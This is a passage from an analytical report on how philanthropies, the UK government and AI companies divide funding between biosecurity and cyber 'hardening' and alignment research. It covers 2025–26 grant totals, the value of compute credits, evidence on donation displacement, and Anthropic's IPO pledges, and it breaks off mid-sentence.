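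- In September it added more than $125 million for public health data.
- In October it awarded $50 million to community organisations.

These sums total $655 million, of which 20% is for resilience. Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication that Manifund cites, counted seven commitments worth $815 million by late September. It found that the Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements but paid out only about $200 million. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion target counts approvals rather than payments, so the Foundation appears to have met it about four months early.

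The resilience grants are much harder to follow. Zaremba gave one total for biosecurity, cyber defence, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November, nearly five months later, the Foundation hadn't published a list of grantees, and no breakdown by area seems to have appeared. The Foundation has been more open about its other programmes. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists all 163 recipients of the community grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names several of the health data projects, such as OpenADMET, which is building open datasets to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug.

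The tax filing covers 2025, so it doesn't identify the resilience grantees. The 2026 filing should, because US charities normally have to name the organisations they fund. But it may not appear before late 2027, since the 2025 filing became public only in December 2026.

Even with a list, the four areas wouldn't divide neatly into hardening and alignment. Biosecurity and cyber defence are hardening. Model safety includes alignment science, but also independent testing, which counts as mixed. The research on young people is meant to inform safety standards and AI product design, so most of it probably counts as governance. The published total establishes only that alignment received between nothing and $130 million. If the four areas had equal shares, about $65 million would go to hardening and at most $32.5 million to alignment and control, but there is no evidence that the shares are equal.

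By November the Foundation had publicly named three people in the resilience team, including a Head of Bio-Resilience, Dan Wattendorf, and was advertising for a programme officer for AI model safety. This is weak evidence that its biosecurity work started earlier. However, Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, joined the Foundation in July, which suggests that it has some interest in alignment.

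### Longview and the smaller funders

Longview has programmes on AI and nuclear weapons, but no separate programme for biosecurity or cyber defence. It had six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones going into 2026, according to Longview's *join 2000 people donating through the ecf*. Large donors can choose between private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and nuclear weapons policy. Someone who gives to the nuclear fund has already decided that the money won't go to AI. Outsiders can't tell how much of Longview's AI spending goes to alignment research, because it sends reports on its private funds only to their donors. It limits the reports so that the funds can support confidential or unusually risky projects.

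SFF publishes much more. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and its annual totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. In 2026 its main round alone recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, of which Tallinn funds $34.1 million and Moskovitz the rest. Most SFF grants aim to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, but grants with that aim don't necessarily fund alignment research. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, labelling requirements and speed limits on AI development, which count as governance and advocacy. They also include off-switches and controls built into hardware, and work on these could be either control research or advocacy.

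SFF divided its 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, so its totals by track don't show how much went to hardening and how much to alignment. A funder can also predict its own allocation poorly. SFF expected the Freedom track to distribute $2 million to $4 million but recommended $31.2 million, almost half the round. SFF has also held separate rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It had no such round for biosecurity or cyber defence, though applicants in those fields could presumably apply to the main round.

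The digest lists Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, at $30 million for 2025 and $100 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is a maximum, as Macroscopic says it plans to give "up to $100m" across all its focus areas. These include preventing AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced AI systems, animal welfare, and "reason & democracy". Some of the money will therefore go to causes unrelated to AI, and work on the welfare of AI systems is neither hardening nor alignment. Preventing misuse could involve hardening, better model safeguards or new laws.

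Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, gave $10 million to AI safety research in 2025 through 27 grants. Its three 2026 calls for proposals covered trustworthy AI, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. Nearly all of this is alignment and control research. Manifund estimates the 2026 total at $20 million, but by November Schmidt hadn't announced winners for any of the three calls. Most of its other AI money supports beneficial uses of AI and research that makes AI more capable, so alignment competes mainly with other science within Schmidt's budget.

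Schmidt and Tallinn have also paid into the AI Safety Fund, alongside other philanthropies and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now manages the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains that backers contributed just over $10 million, partly for independent evaluations of what AI models can do and how safe they are. Because those evaluations could serve either alignment or resilience, contributions to the fund count as mixed, even when the donor's other AI grants are clearly for alignment.

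Several small funders treat AI safety and biosecurity as one field. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million to people and projects in both. It also publishes a list of projects it would like someone to start. In November all ten were in biosecurity, with AI safety projects to follow. The GTR AI Safety Fund, to which the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, covers cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Biosecurity and alignment applicants can compete for the same money in funds like these, but the sums are small. The digest forecasts about $21 million from the two combined in 2026.

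Astralis, a charity with British and Swedish branches, plans to distribute about $100 million in 2026. It concentrates on international cooperation and on building up AI safety organisations in Asia and Europe, so much of its spending probably counts as governance. A funder with similar goals could have spent that money on alignment research or hardening, so governance is a third option that is easy to overlook when the debate is framed as a choice between those two.

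Like the OpenAI Foundation, Founders Pledge presents some of its giving as building resilience. It argues that resilience is neglected because many AI donors have concentrated on preventing the release of unsafe systems, while fewer have paid for defences in case prevention fails. It gives no figures for this, and its announced grant of $156,770 for policy research at the Center for a New American Security is tiny compared with Coefficient's budgets. Coefficient's figures support part of the argument, since its AI portfolio received more than five times as much as biosecurity in 2025. But Founders Pledge's own list of resilience measures includes closing gaps in protection against pandemics. With biosecurity included, resilience received at least $65 million from one funder in 2025, so the field is smaller than AI safety but still has substantial funding.

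### What the figures add up to

The table below uses the funders' own totals where they exist.

| Funder and programme | Year | Amount | Category | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | 2025 | $351m | Mixed | Funder's total, not split by type |
| Coefficient Giving, AI | 2026 | over $1bn | Mixed | Funder's forecast |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | 2025 | $65m | Hardening | Funder's total |
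| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | 2026, to September | over $150m | Hardening | Funder's total for part of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | 2026 | over $130m | Mixed | Not final when announced; no grantee list by November |
| Longview | 2025 | over $60m | Mixed | Staff member's post |
| Longview | 2026 | $200m | Mixed | Target from material since removed |
| SFF | 2025 | $34m | Mixed | Funder's list of grants |
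| SFF, main round | 2026 | $63m | Mixed | Funder's list, still open to revision |
| Macroscopic | 2025 | $30m | Mixed | Digest figure |
| Macroscopic | 2026 | up to $100m | Mixed | Ceiling that includes other causes |
| Astralis | 2026 | about $100m | Mixed | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | 2025 | $10m | Alignment and control | Announced programme |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | 2026 | $20m | Alignment and control | Compiler's estimate |
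| Founders Pledge, policy research grant | Not stated | $156,770 | Governance and advocacy | Funder's figure |

The 2025 rows total $550 million, but only $75 million of that falls clearly into one category, with $65 million for hardening and $10 million for alignment and control. The rest is mixed, so the published totals can't narrow the ratio between the two much beyond a wide range. At one extreme, counting only the clearly categorized money, hardening received more than six times as much as alignment. This almost certainly understates alignment's share, because a good part of Coefficient's $351 million must have paid for alignment research. At the other extreme, counting all the mixed money as alignment, alignment received about seven times as much as hardening. This overstates alignment's share, because the mixed money also includes governance and fieldbuilding.

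Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation have the largest identifiable hardening budgets. For 2026, Coefficient's two programmes and the Foundation's resilience grants come to about $1.28 billion. Hardening is roughly 12% of this if the Foundation put none of its resilience money into biosecurity or cyber defence, and 22% if it put all of it there. Both estimates assume that Coefficient's AI portfolio contains no hardening. If a tenth of that portfolio were cyber defence for hospitals and the like, hardening's share would rise by about eight percentage points. The remaining 78% to 88% covers everything other than hardening, not only alignment.

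None of these figures shows what the funders would otherwise have done with the money. Coefficient's AI and biosecurity budgets both slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. This could have happened because donors were willing to spend more on everything, or because they had fixed a combined total for the two areas and kept the proportions the same. In the second case, every extra dollar for biosecurity was a dollar that the AI teams could have had.

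## How governments and AI companies have divided theirs

The UK government funds both alignment research and hardening, and publishes figures for each. Its AI Security Institute has run a grant programme for each kind of work, and in October 2026 the government announced a biosecurity laboratory with much more funding than either programme. AI companies have also supported both kinds of work in Britain, mostly with computing power and access to their models, which are harder to value than cash.

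### Two grant programmes at one institute

The hardening programme came first. In October 2024 the institute, then named the AI Safety Institute, invited proposals for protecting society against deepfakes, misinformation, cyber-attacks and AI systems that fail unexpectedly in places such as banks. According to *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* (2024), the first phase of these Systemic Safety Grants offered about 20 projects up to £200,000 each, using £4 million from a fund of £8.5 million. The institute ran the scheme with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* later announced 20 winners and described the aim as increasing "societal resilience to AI-related risks". Most of this counts as hardening, though a project on why AI systems fail might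 improve the systems themselves.

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New backers added £12 million the following February, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. On these figures, the institute's alignment programme was nearly seven times the size of the first phase of its resilience programme.

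But much of the £27 million may not be British public money. The press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists 14 backers besides the institute, including two British public research funders, an Australian government department, a Canadian research institute, several philanthropies and four technology companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and is the only backer whose contribution has been published. British taxpayers therefore contributed at most about £21 million, and probably a good deal less. Schmidt Sciences is also a backer, so some of the money may already be counted in the philanthropic totals.

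Only part of the support is cash. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes grants, computing resources from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and venture capital for companies that sell alignment tools. DIGIT, a technology news site, put the cloud computing credits at up to £5 million. If the original £15 million included them, up to a third of it was computing power.

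The cost of the first round is also unclear. According to the press release, £27 million was "available" and a second round was due in the summer, but The Alignment Project reports on its website that it awarded over £27 million in the first round alone. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000, and a second round would have needed new money.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million, less than a fifth of what the government later gave the biosecurity lab. Reviewers may have turned some of the 41 down because they were weak, so the field might not have used the whole £18 million well, but the size of the shortlist suggests that at least some of it could have funded good alignment research.

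### The October 2026 package

The balance changed on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It also announced a large funding increase for the AI Security Institute. The table shows the security part of the package beside the two earlier programmes.

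| Programme | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, first phase (2024) | £4m | Hardening |
| Alignment Project (2025–26) | £27m, from public and private backers | Alignment and control |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (2026) | £100m, plus up to £200m in company support | Hardening |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (2026) | £65m | Hardening |
| National Cyber Shield (2026) | £60m | Hardening |
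| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities (2026) | £70m | Hardening |
| Addition for the AI Security Institute (2026) | £120m | Mixed |

The five items from 2026 total £415 million of public money. Hardening gets £295 million, or 71%. The remaining £120 million could pay for alignment research, but HM Treasury describes it as funding for testing AI systems and developing technical standards, and doesn't mention alignment. Even if the institute spent all of it on alignment, hardening would get about two and a half times as much.

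The Budget contained at least one more item that is hard to classify. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Helping a hospital recover from such an incident is hardening, while working out why the agent misbehaved, so that developers can prevent a repeat, is closer to alignment and control. The unit counts as mixed because the money is not broken down between the two.

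### Whether an alignment budget fell

No published alignment budget fell when the government funded the lab. The institute's planned budget drops slightly, but that drop dates from a year earlier. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published research plans that gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. The extra £120 million more than reverses the cut. If it covers the same four years and the earlier plan still stands, the institute's total for that period rises from £240 million to £360 million, or from £60 million to an average of £90 million a year.

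However, the institute appears as a single row in DSIT's plans, with no separate figure for alignment research. If managers moved £5 million from alignment grants to testing cyber capabilities, the row would stay the same. DSIT also said that its figures were only a guide and that it would move money away from programmes that underspent or didn't deliver. The plans therefore rule out a cut to the institute as a whole, but not a smaller cut inside it.

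Whether alignment would have received more without the lab depends on how the Treasury set the total. The Chancellor may have set aside £415 million for AI security and then divided it up, in which case the lab competed with the institute and two cyber defence programmes. Or he may have fixed one sum for all AI spending. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts that larger package at more than £700 million, including money for British AI companies, a chip design academy and AI projects run by regional mayors. Money saved on a smaller lab could then have gone to the chip design academy instead. If he fixed neither sum, the lab may have competed with hospitals or tax cuts.

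techUK, a trade association for technology companies, describes the AI security and cyber funding as new money, in contrast to the quantum computing funds, which it says the government had repackaged. That is some evidence that the lab wasn't paid for by cutting an existing AI programme. But techUK had lobbied for a larger AI Security Institute budget, and was celebrating having got one.

Some of the biosecurity money would probably not have gone to alignment anyway. The government published its Biological Security Strategy in 2023, and the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes a new vaccine factory and significant investment in a network of national biosecurity centres. The human health, animal health and defence science agencies in the new initiative would need disease surveillance even without AI. The displacement share may be close to zero for the £65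 million that goes to surveillance and countermeasures. It is less clear for the lab, because the government presented it as an AI institution and a counterpart to the AI Security Institute.

The institute and the lab also now answer to the same department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute out of DSIT in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office announced the lab three months later. Ministers there could in principle weigh one against the other, but the lab will be an independent non-profit, so moving staff and money between them won't be as simple as it would be between two teams in one office.

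The lab could also compete with alignment research for private donations, even if it took nothing from the alignment budget. The government wants philanthropists to support the lab too, according to its announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. A grant from a health charity would not reduce alignment funding. But the donors most likely to be interested in AI and biosecurity include Coefficient Giving and others that already fund alignment, and a gift from one of them could use money that might otherwise have gone to an alignment project.

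### What the companies contribute

OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the lab with up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution. None of it is cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing power and model credits, which are prepaid use of its AI models. Through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, it will also give the lab's scientists "trusted access", which lets vetted users work with its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million covers credits, similar access and technical support from its staff.

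The table separates the companies' contributions by form. It covers the British programmes and one investment, and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

| Company | Money | Credits and computing power | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m for the Alignment Project; an equity stake in Red Queen Bio | £100m for the lab | None announced |
| Anthropic | Not published | Computing for the Alignment Project, value not published; up to £100m for the lab | Technical support for the lab, included in the £100m |
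| Google DeepMind | None announced | Possible access to its Gemini and science models for the lab | Joint research with the lab; one adviser to the Alignment Project |
| Nvidia | None announced | $250m over five years for AI safety and security research | None announced |

The start-up Red Queen Bio works on defences against biological threats. OpenAI could later sell its shares in Red Queen Bio, as Coefficient Giving could with its investments, so the stake may cost OpenAI less than a grant of the same size.

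Google DeepMind isn't among the Alignment Project's listed backers, although one of its scientists sits on the advisory board. It has mostly offered the lab its researchers' time, with no stated monetary value. A few good biosecurity scientists could easily be worth more to the lab than several million pounds of credits, but their time wouldn't count toward a total of announced funding.

Funding across the industry is more evenly divided than OpenAI's two British contributions, which give about £18 to hardening for every £1 to alignment. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, promised British researchers $50 million a year in computing, or $250 million in total (CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, 2026). At the exchange rate CNA used ten days later, the total is worth about £187 million, nearly as much as the credits for the biosecurity lab.

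Not all of Nvidia's donation will go to alignment, however. Nvidia says that most of it will support the wider community of British safety and security researchers. The rest will go to three groups whose interests include new open-source AI designs, systems that keep learning, and robots. The donation counts as mixed because some of these groups' work could make AI safer and some could just make it more capable.

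### Why £100 million in credits doesn't cost £100 million

The face value of a credit is what a customer would have paid for the same use. The company's cost is usually lower, because the price includes a profit margin and recipients often don't use all their credits. If it costs OpenAI 40p to supply £1 of model use, and the lab uses three-quarters of its £100 million in credits, they would cost OpenAI £30 million. Both figures are assumptions, because OpenAI hasn't published either one.

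On those numbers, OpenAI's spending on the lab would be about five times its gift to the Alignment Project, down from 18 times at face value. If the lab used all its credits, each £1 of use would have to cost OpenAI less than 6p for the two to be equal. That could happen if the lab ran its work at night on chips that would otherwise be idle, because OpenAI would then pay for little more than electricity.

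If the company has no spare chips, the cost is much higher, because it could have sold every hour the lab uses at full price. So the same £100 million of credits might cost £6 million in a year of low demand and £100 million when demand exceeds supply. The cost of longer-term pledges is especially uncertain because prices and demand can both change before the recipient uses the credits.

The credits' value to the lab differs from both. If the lab would have bought £20 million of model use anyway, the credits save it £20 million, which it can spend on virologists or laboratory equipment. The other £80 million in credits is worth only what the extra use helps its scientists discover. The lab can't pay salaries with credits, and it might well prefer £50 million in cash to £100 million in credits. Adding the companies' £200 million to the government's £100 million therefore gives a total that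 measures neither what the lab costs nor what it can buy.

### How credits can compete with alignment research

Using credits takes up chips, so credits could compete with alignment research even if no funding is moved away from it. Researchers inside an AI company need computing power to train experimental models and test whether oversight methods work, and researchers outside it often need credits for the same company's models. A biosecurity lab that asks Anthropic to run millions of queries may need the same chips as these researchers.

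The effect depends on which use of computing power the company cuts. Suppose credits for defenders take 1% of the computing power in Gan's example lab, where safety research has 5%. If the company takes all of it from serving customers, safety research loses nothing. If the company cuts every use in proportion, safety research loses only 1% of its computing power. But if managers treat the credits as part of the company's safety effort and take them from the safety budget, safety research loses a fifth of its computing power.

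The pledges to the lab are probably too small to matter in the first two cases. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* notes that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. At face value, £100 million is about $134 million, or roughly 1% of that, and the lab will presumably use it over several years. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to cyber defence is larger and would pose a greater risk to alignment researchers if most of it takes the form of credits.

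A company can also limit the damage by choosing when the work runs. A long search through protein designs can wait until the evening, but a team responding to a live cyber-attack needs answers at once. Alignment experiments can usually wait too, so they may be the easiest to postpone when defenders urgently need chips. A delay of a few hours does little harm, but repeated delays in the last weeks before a model's release could mean that researchers finish their tests after customers have started using it.

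### The missing figure for internal alignment research

AI companies do most of their alignment research themselves, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish comparable totals for it. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the gift would complement the company's internal alignment work, but she didn't say how large that work was. It is therefore hard to tell from the public contributions in the table how the companies divide their resources.

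If Anthropic spends 1% of $12 billion on internal alignment research, that comes to $120 million a year, slightly less than the face value of all the credits it has pledged to the biosecurity lab. At 5%, it would spend $600 million a year, several times the value of those credits. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, so they don't know whether Anthropic gives more to hardening or to alignment.

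Without these totals, the public also can't see how spending changes over time. Anthropic could cut internal alignment research from 3% of its expenses to 2% and announce a large gift to defenders in the same month, and the public would see only the gift. If Anthropic instead increased both, it would get no credit for the increase in alignment research.

Publishing a single total for alignment research would help, but companies would have to agree on what to include. Teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and is also part of selling a product. Research on understanding a model's internal workings may also help engineers make it more capable. One company might count all of this work as alignment and another none of it, so the first would appear to spend far more. Separate figures for staff and computing power, each with a short description of the work included, would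 be more useful than one dollar total. With two or three years of such figures, outsiders could at least check whether a company's alignment research shrank when its gifts to defenders grew.

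## Whether hardening money displaces alignment money

Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets grew together, but they may still have competed. If its donors set a combined total for 2025, keeping biosecurity at its 2024 level would have left the AI teams with $386 million rather than $351 million. If the donors decided on each programme separately, the AI teams would have had $351 million regardless of what biosecurity received.

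A researcher can tell the cases apart only if something makes one kind of spending more urgent without affecting the other. Natural disasters do this for household giving, because they create a sudden need for relief but don't change how much cancer charities and art museums need. Economists have used disasters to estimate how much of the new giving comes out of donations to other causes. There doesn't seem to be a similar study of AI funders, so the household research is the closest thing to a measurement of the displacement share.

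### Household giving after disasters

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied 327 tornadoes that each killed at least one person in the United States between 2002 and 2017. They compared the donations claimed on tax returns in about 27,000 postal areas in years with a deadly tornado in the state and years without one. Because people hit by a storm may have less to give, they concentrated on residents of the same state who lived more than 20 miles from its path. These residents' total donations rose by about $2.2 million for each death, which would not have happened if they had only moved money from one charity to another.

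The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about $4.3 million. Charities in the donors' own areas didn't lose money on average, and in an earlier version of the paper Deryugina and Marx could rule out a substitution rate above 16%. But tax returns don't show which charities received the money, so they could have missed a loss to charities in other states.

In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) studied whether disaster appeals take donations from other charities. They used records of 4.5 million donations that 107,559 people in Britain made between June 2009 and July 2014 through accounts that work like bank accounts for giving. The Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of 13 large aid charities, ran six national appeals in that period. Weekly donations to the committee and its members rose by 381% in the first five weeks after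 an appeal, and averaged about 70% above normal over 20 weeks. Donations to all other charities rose by 10% at first, then fell below normal, and were almost unchanged over the 20 weeks as a whole. If the appeals had taken all their money from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5% of their donations, and the study could statistically reject a loss that large. Total giving rose by nearly 7%.

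Donations to health charities ended up about 5% below normal over the 20 weeks, so a result of zero for charities as a whole can hide a loss for one group. Account holders can't take their money back once they have paid it in, so some of the extra giving may have come from balances that would have gone to charity eventually. This is less of a worry because Scharf and colleagues found no significant change after the twentieth week.

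It isn't clear why other charities gain at first. Smith suggested in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022) that a disaster appeal reminds people of the other causes they support. The 2017 paper had argued against this, because people who gave nothing to the appeals didn't give more to other charities either. The gain was also temporary. If a biosecurity campaign brought in alignment donations in the same way, a funder who counted them after five weeks would think donations had increased when they had only come earlier.

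Other research finds more displacement. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8%. The percentages apply to different dollar totals, so they don't show how much of the increase in Red Cross gifts came from political donations, and six weeks may be too short to tell whether those donations were lost or only delayed. Many laboratory experiments also find that people who get the chance to give to one charity give less to others. Deryugina and Marx quote a 2019 review in which Gee and Meer called the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for giving "decidedly mixed".

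Even if the household evidence were clear, it would be a poor guide to how a large foundation behaves. A family that gives more to tornado victims can spend less on restaurants. Charitable giving is only about 2% of US national income, so households have plenty of other spending to cut. A foundation has already set its money aside for charity, so if it gives more to pathogen detection, it has to give less to something else, now or in a later year, unless the grant attracts a new donor.

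Alignment and hardening probably also compete more directly for money than the causes in these studies. Someone who gives to tornado victims may never have considered giving to the local orchestra instead, but a funder worried about AI may well compare biosecurity and alignment directly. Unusual decisions also tend to cancel out among 107,559 donors, whereas Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient's money. If they changed their minds, Coefficient's displacement share could move from 0 in one year to 1 in the next.

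### Estimates for four kinds of payer

Nobody has measured the displacement share for AI funders. The rough estimates below are judgements based on how each funder sets its budget and what it would probably have funded instead.

| Payer | Estimated displacement share | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation with one pot for catastrophic risks | 0.4 to 0.8 | The ranked list of applicants, including those just below the cut-off |
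| Foundation with separate programmes | 0.1 to 0.4 | Budget papers showing whether donors set a joint total |
| Government department | 0 to 0.1 | Rejected spending bids and transfers between budget lines |
| New donor with no fixed plan | −0.2 to 0.6 | Donors' plans, recorded before anyone approached them about hardening |

In the earlier example with invented values, hardening was worth funding as long as the share stayed below 0.44. Separate programmes and government departments fall below that threshold, while the other two could be above or below it.

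The simplest case is a single fund, such as the GTR AI Safety Fund. If it turns down a biosecurity project, the money goes to the next applicant, who may work on alignment, cyber defence or training policy staff. If alignment applicants would have received 0.5 to 0.8 of the money, that is the share of the biosecurity grant that comes out of alignment funding. The share is a little lower if the fund would have found extra money for a good project, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund apparently did when its Freedom track far outgrew its planned size in 2026. A list of the applicants who narrowly missed funding would show who lost out, but funders generally publish only the grants they make.

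Coefficient Giving is the obvious example of a foundation with separate programmes. If it had spread its 2025 biosecurity money over its other spending in proportion, about 37 cents of each dollar would have gone to the AI portfolio and most of the rest to causes such as global health. Alignment and control make up only part of the AI portfolio. If they make up half, they would have received about 20 cents of each dollar, or less if the donors would have kept some of the money invested. If AI and biosecurity shared a single spending limit, the figure would be 50 cents or more.

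Budget papers could show whether the biosecurity and AI teams share a spending limit. If an outbreak led the biosecurity team to spend an extra $50 million and the AI teams then closed a call for proposals early, that would be good evidence of displacement. The evidence so far is weaker. In 2026, biosecurity grants grew faster than the team had expected, yet the AI teams committed more in August alone than in all of 2025. The AI total might still have been higher if biosecurity spending had grown more slowly.

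The same method gives a share of about 0.1 for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. If the Treasury had divided the lab's £100 million among the other AI security items in its October 2026 package, the AI Security Institute would have received about £38 million. If the institute spent a quarter of that on alignment research, alignment would have gained just under £10 million. This assumes that the Treasury first fixed a total for AI security. If the alternative was hospitals or tax cuts, the share is close to zero. Rejected bids would show what the Treasury would have funded instead, but governments seldom publish them. The available evidence is that no published alignment budget fell, and that the trade association techUK described the money as new.

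The range of estimates is widest for new donors because little is known about what they would otherwise do with their money. Someone who became rich at an AI company and already worries about losing control of AI might have given most of their donations to alignment, so an adviser who persuades them to fund biosecurity instead could displace 60 cents of alignment money per dollar. Another donor might have spent the money on a house, in which case alignment loses nothing. If a pandemic project is what first interests a donor in AI risk, alignment may gain money, which would make the displaced share negative.

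The household studies are more relevant to these donors, who give from private wealth and so can raise their total. But the median person in the British data gave £450 a year, and a multimillionaire with an adviser may behave differently. Advisers could find out by asking clients what they plan to support before showing them any options, then comparing the answers with their later gifts. Nobody seems to have published data of this kind. Many of the new donors who matter most for AI are Anthropic employees, and in late 2026 most of their wealth was still in shares they couldn't yet give away.

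### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 60 times what the 13 funders in Manifund's digest expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. TechCrunch has estimated the value of three further commitments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

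| Commitment | Approximate value | How firm it is | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | Not legally binding | No money distributed |
| Staff pledges of shares | $23bn | Depends on employees following through | Many staff can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff gifts | $53bn | More than 550 million shares reserved, but the match depends on staff giving first | Mostly waiting for the staff gifts |
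| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $80bn | Anthropic owns the fund, which has no required annual payout | $200m committed to studying AI's effect on workers |

Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents show the founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the founders can withdraw it. By late November, Anthropic had given $50 million to the city of San Francisco. In February it had let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, so some of them could already have donated. No total for those donations seems to be public.

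The values are also unstable. TechCrunch assumed a share price of about $95, but the IPO price was $83, and the shares fell below that within a week. At $83 instead of $95, the Public Benefit Fund is worth about $10 billion less, a difference more than five times the 2026 total for all 13 funders in the digest.

The Public Benefit Fund may do little for either alignment or hardening. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company rather than a charitable foundation, so it doesn't have to publish tax returns. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic has promised to account for the fund's activities and to keep its shares out of lobbying and politics. The fund may also directly pay people whose jobs AI affects. If it paid for a pathogen detector, the money might otherwise have gone to those workers or stayed in the fund.

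Staff gifts are more likely to reach alignment. People interviewed by TechCrunch expected much of the money to go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The company adds three dollars to each dollar given by longer-serving staff, and one dollar to each dollar given by newer staff. If the matching money goes to the charity the employee chooses, a longer-serving employee who switches a $1 million gift from alignment to biosecurity could move $4 million.

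The founders may have broader interests. NDTV reported that when their CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote about the pledge in January 2026, he praised the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, for saving tens of millions of lives. KSL reported that at least one founder planned to donate to a US savings scheme for children. If a founder funds hardening with money that would otherwise have gone to HIV treatment, it takes nothing from alignment.

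Rich donors often take a long time to give. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites a study of billionaires who promised to give away at least half their wealth. It found that the combined wealth of the original American signers had grown by 283% in 15 years, and that much of their giving had gone to private foundations instead of directly to charities. Anthropic's staff could similarly delay by using donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already committed to charity until the donor recommends a recipient. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs such accounts for Anthropic staff, expects them to give faster than earlier generations did. He may be right, though his company has a business interest in the accounts.

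### How much alignment research can absorb

Even if the founders keep their promise, alignment research may not be able to use the money well. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before extra money does little good. It depends on how many trained researchers, managers and promising projects the field has, and on whether there are enough grantmakers to assess the projects.

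*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a forum post from July 2026, presents a scenario model of this problem. The model starts with the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then accounts for how much they can sell, how much they pay out each year and how much goes to other causes. In the base case, annual funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat until 2035. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. Its capacity catches up with annual funding in 2033, by which time about $20 billion has accumulated unspent.

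The two sources provide about $34 billion between 2028 and 2032, of which the field absorbs about $14 billion. Absorbing even that much requires the field's capacity to grow by nearly 60% a year.

PierreChuzeville describes the model as a scenario and invites criticism. Several of its assumptions look doubtful:

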